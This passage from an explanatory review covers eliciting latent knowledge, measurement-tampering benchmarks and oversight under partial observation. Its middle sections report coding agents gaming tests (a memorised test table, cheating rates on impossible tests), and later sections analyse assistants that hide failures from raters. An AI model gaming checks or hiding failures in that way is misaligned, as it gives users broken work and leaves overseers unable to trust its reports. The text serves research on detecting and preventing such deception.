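The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, so they have the same training error. If a person mislabels an example, the human simulator has a lower error because it reproduces the mistake. As with Demski's bridges, the labels contain information about both the world and the people who supplied them, and training can fit either.

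As one remedy, Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the building and try to fool other people. The operator then supplies the labels, because she knows what she did. Suppose a person could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will make mistakes in training, while the direct translator will not.

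Training might instead produce a reporter that simulates an ideal observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter makes no more mistakes in training than the direct translator. But it fails if the system later exploits a physical effect that no person understands, because the ideal observer uses a human model of the world.

Christiano and colleagues also consider AI systems that help people understand more, and penalties for reporters that are complex, slow or inconsistent. They describe how each might fail, though they admit that some of these counterexamples are far from conclusive. They want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible way it could fail. Their arguments therefore show that ordinary training isn't guaranteed to produce a direct translator, but not that it is likely to produce a human simulator.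 In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that a method meeting this standard exists.

### Work on latent knowledge in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have evidence that language models contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work on "quirky" models, which are trained to sometimes give wrong answers. A probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could recover the correct ones. *MechELK* (2026) tests its method on three open models, using material that includes 1,200 factual questions for quirky models. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies how to extract a secret word that a model refuses to output.

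To score the methods in these tests, researchers need to know the answers already. When they do, the truth is the same as what a well-informed person would say, so a method could succeed by finding either one in the model. The tests therefore show that models can hold information they don't report, but they don't show that the methods would reveal a fact that no person could check.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, change the training instead of examining the model's internal activity. They attach to each training example a description of the judge who will reward the answer. When they use the model, they describe a better judge than any used in training.

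In one experiment, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting it, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 depending on how suggestible the judge was. Training without descriptions of the judge left the rate of false agreement at 47.9%. When training included accurate descriptions, and the model was afterwards told that the judge was not at all suggestible, the rate averaged 21.6%. Three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

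Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than agreeing with it. If all values of s were equally common, agreeing with a wrong answer would earn 1 on average, the same as rejecting it, so a model without descriptions would have little reason to check the sum. With the descriptions, the model could learn when checking would increase its reward, and it extended the pattern to a slightly stricter judge. To protect the diamond, a model would have to extend the pattern from human judges to one who can detect what no human can, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model would do that.

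### Detecting false measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for which the researchers know both the measurements and the true outcomes. Each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In *trusted* examples, the measurements are always right. In *untrusted* examples, sometimes every measurement indicates success even though the outcome didn't occur. The paper calls these cases fake positives, and cases of genuine success real positives. A detector can learn from the measurements, but the researchers reserve the true outcomes of the untrusted examples for scoring.

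The dataset closest to the guarded diamond consists of short computer programs in which a protector and a robber act on a simulated vault. Three measurements check the vault's contents. The dataset has 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted examples, all three measurements correctly indicate that the diamond is there. In another 10%, all three indicate this but the diamond is missing, so one in five of these positive results is false.

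The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One method trains a probe on a language model's internal activity to recognise the untrusted cases in which the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests that something has interfered with at least one of them. The probe is then applied to cases where every measurement indicates success. This can work only if successful and unsuccessful tampering produce similar activity inside the model.

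| Material | Outcome to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs acting on a vault | The diamond is still there | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The AI really makes the profit | Three methods beat the baselines but remained far from perfect |
| Instructions for rewriting a text | The text meets a certain condition | The disagreement method beat the baselines but fell short of a probe trained on true outcomes |
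| Computer functions | The function is correct | The baselines did better than most of the new methods |

The new methods did worst on the collection of functions, which is the closest to a practical problem. Roger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the language model, which was poor at predicting both the measurements and the true outcomes on this material. A detector can also score well by ranking cases correctly without providing a threshold for raising an alarm.

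These results show that a model trained to predict measurements can contain usable information about the state being measured. Demski's model-utility learning and Hibbard's agent both need such information, but a system can have it without caring about the state. The results provide no direct evidence about any model's goals, because the language models only made predictions and the tampering was part of the examples.

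### Coding agents that pass their tests

Later experiments studied systems that act, such as coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs. The user of a coding agent wants a program that works, but often checks only whether it passes a set of automated tests. Researchers can separately measure whether the program passes those tests (the signal) and, approximately, whether it works (the state).

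Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written description of the task required. A program that met the description would pass both sets, so Zhao and colleagues measured the gap:

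gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap for Anthropic's Claude Code was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for a solution. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size only roughly predicted the gap. Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close it.

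Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, but an agent that tried to build a working database but lacked the skill would also produce a gap. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as we would expect if lack of skill were part of the cause. Lack of skill less easily explains why one agent that was supposed to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, instead produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

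*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) set agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, then compared three ways to detect it, which were hidden tests, language models acting as judges, and a check for changes to the test files. The judges were very good at recognising clear cases, and hidden tests added little. The study found explicit cheating by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Unlike a pass rate, reading an agent's work can distinguish an honest bug from code written to recognise the tests.

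*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) rules out lack of skill by making the tests contradict the task. For instance, a description might ask for a function that adds two numbers while a test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program fails this test, so an agent can pass only by violating the description, even though the researchers told it to put the description first. On tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% when one test had a wrong answer and 54% when the tests also contradicted one another. It passed only 2.9% of short programming problems in which one test had a wrong answer.

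Small changes to the instructions had large effects.

| Model and tasks | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | Told to stop and explain if a test is faulty | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short problems | Told to stop and explain if a test is faulty | More than 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, software projects | Can stop and ask for a person's help | 54% | 9% |
| o3, software projects | Can stop and ask for a person's help | 49% | 12% |

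The impossible tests offer a choice between the signal and the state, much like the choice in Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. The models often chose the signal, and not for lack of ability. But if GPT-5 had cared only about passing tests, an instruction to report faulty ones would not have stopped it from choosing the signal. It may have treated the tests, the description and the instructions as evidence of what the user wanted, and weighed them differently when the wording changed. Or training may have taught it to seek approval, which it expected to lose by ignoring an explicit instruction. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

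The models were not being trained during the experiment, so passing a test also earned them no reward. Their cheating might be a habit that earlier training had rewarded rather than an attempt to get anything. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also had almost no opportunity to cheat, and they did worse on ordinary tasks. Hiding the tests therefore prevents cheating without showing what the models would prefer.

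### Raters who see only part of what happened

Many systems learn from people's judgements as well as from tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour, and training makes it behave more like the examples they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what happens when these people see only part of the behaviour. In the paper's model, a rater forms a belief about what happened and usually prefers the example with the higher expected value under that belief. Training then favours the behaviour that *looks* best to the rater on average.

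Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software while a rater reads a log. The assistant can fail in two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, it makes its work look better by increasing how much the rater overestimates it. In *overjustification*, it does worse work in order to reduce how much the rater underestimates it. They compare overjustification to a student who spends a whole meeting proving to an adviser that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

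Suppose each installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 3, a failure that the rater can see is worth −1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The first program's log always shows a success, but the assistant can hide a failure, which makes that failure worth −2. If the log doesn't mention the program, the rater thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 0.9 chance that it did nothing. The second program's log shows nothing after a success unless the assistant produces a long report, which reduces the value of the success to 2. If this log shows nothing, the rater thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the installation succeeded and a 0.9 chance that the assistant did nothing.

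| Program | What the assistant does | True value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Installs openly | 1 | 1 |
| First | Installs and hides any failure | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| First | Does nothing | 0 | −0.2 |
| Second | Installs with a short log | 1 | −0.35 |
| Second | Installs with a long report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | Does nothing | 0 | 0.3 |

Training on these ratings favours an assistant that hides failures of the first program (deceptive inflation) and writes long reports about the second (overjustification). Making the rater more trusting doesn't solve the problem. If she thought silence about the second program meant success half the time, doing nothing would look worth 1.5 to her, and the assistant would learn not to install that program at all.

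Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever training on partial observations favours the wrong behaviour. Let J be the true value of a way of behaving and J_obs how good it looks. Suppose A is truly best but doesn't look best, while B looks best but isn't truly best. Then J_obs(B) > J_obs(A) and J(B) < J(A), so

J_obs(B) − J(B) > J_obs(A) − J(A).

The difference J_obs − J equals the rater's average overestimate minus her average underestimate. If this difference is larger for B than for A, then B must increase the overestimate or reduce the underestimate. If B increases the overestimate, it shows deceptive inflation, because it also looks better than A. If B reduces the underestimate, it shows overjustification, because it is also worse than A.

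The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It concerns behaviour that is optimal according to the ratings, which real training may not reach. It also doesn't show that the system intends to deceive anyone, since the definitions involve only values and the rater's errors. If the rater knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J, just as Daniel's friend's message can't raise his average belief when he knows about the arrangement. But Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic.

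### Recovering what the rater wanted

The no-free-lunch theorem about corrupted rewards applies when any error is possible. Lang and colleagues ask what designers could learn if the rater's errors came entirely from her beliefs, and they knew those beliefs. Her judgement of an observation o depends on

Σ B(s | o) · G(s),

where s is a full sequence of states, B(s | o) is the probability she gives it after seeing o, and G(s) is its true value to her. With enough comparisons, the designers can work out this sum for every observation, apart from a constant. They can recover G itself only if no other possible value function would give the same sums.

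The first program does not meet this condition because its log looks the same after every success, whether or not the assistant was ready to hide a failure. Suppose the rater thinks these two kinds of success are equally likely. Their average value to her is 3 if each is worth 3, but also if the open installation is worth −7 and the one where the assistant was ready to hide a failure is worth 13. Her ratings fit both pairs of values, and designers who adopted the second pair would train the assistant to hide failures. In Lang and colleagues' version of the second program, the ratings determine G up to a constant.

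Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a method that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the ratings in that setting fitted more than one value function. They also prove that when the ratings do determine G, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about G.

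People don't really assign probabilities to whole sequences of states, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In a 2017 experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. If the designers had known what these people believed, they could have concluded that people valued grasping, and rewarded that instead.

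In this model, a rating is the sum of the values of the features, each multiplied by how strongly the rater believes it is present. Suppose she cares about whether the hand holds the ball and whether the hand is undamaged. If every video convinces her of both or of neither, the designers can learn only their total value. If another video convinces her that a damaged hand is holding the ball, the designers can work out each value separately. Her belief about that video can be false, as long as the designers know what it is. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all observations vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

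Designers rarely have a complete list of the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré show that a substitute model can be enough if it can represent every value function and every pattern of ratings that the true model allows. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model, but leave practical tests to later work. The pretrained model's internal features would have to translate into the person's own, which is a version of the pointers problem.

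In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that methods based on raters' beliefs require someone to specify those beliefs by hand, which is impractical for open-ended tasks. They train a second model to read the full record of what an agent did and point out deception. A verifier checks each accusation, and the agent loses reward when the verifier confirms one. They prove that the agent's best policy is then honest if the verifier's errors are small enough and the penalty exceeds what the agent could gain by deception. In experiments with small language models, the method reduced deception and improved task performance.

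This approach gives the evaluator more to observe, so it helps when the record contains evidence that the monitor can find and the verifier can recognise. It would have caught the assistant that hid its failed installations, but it would miss a plan to steal the diamond by means that neither the monitor nor the verifier understood. Li and colleagues say that reliable oversight of increasingly capable agents remains an open problem.
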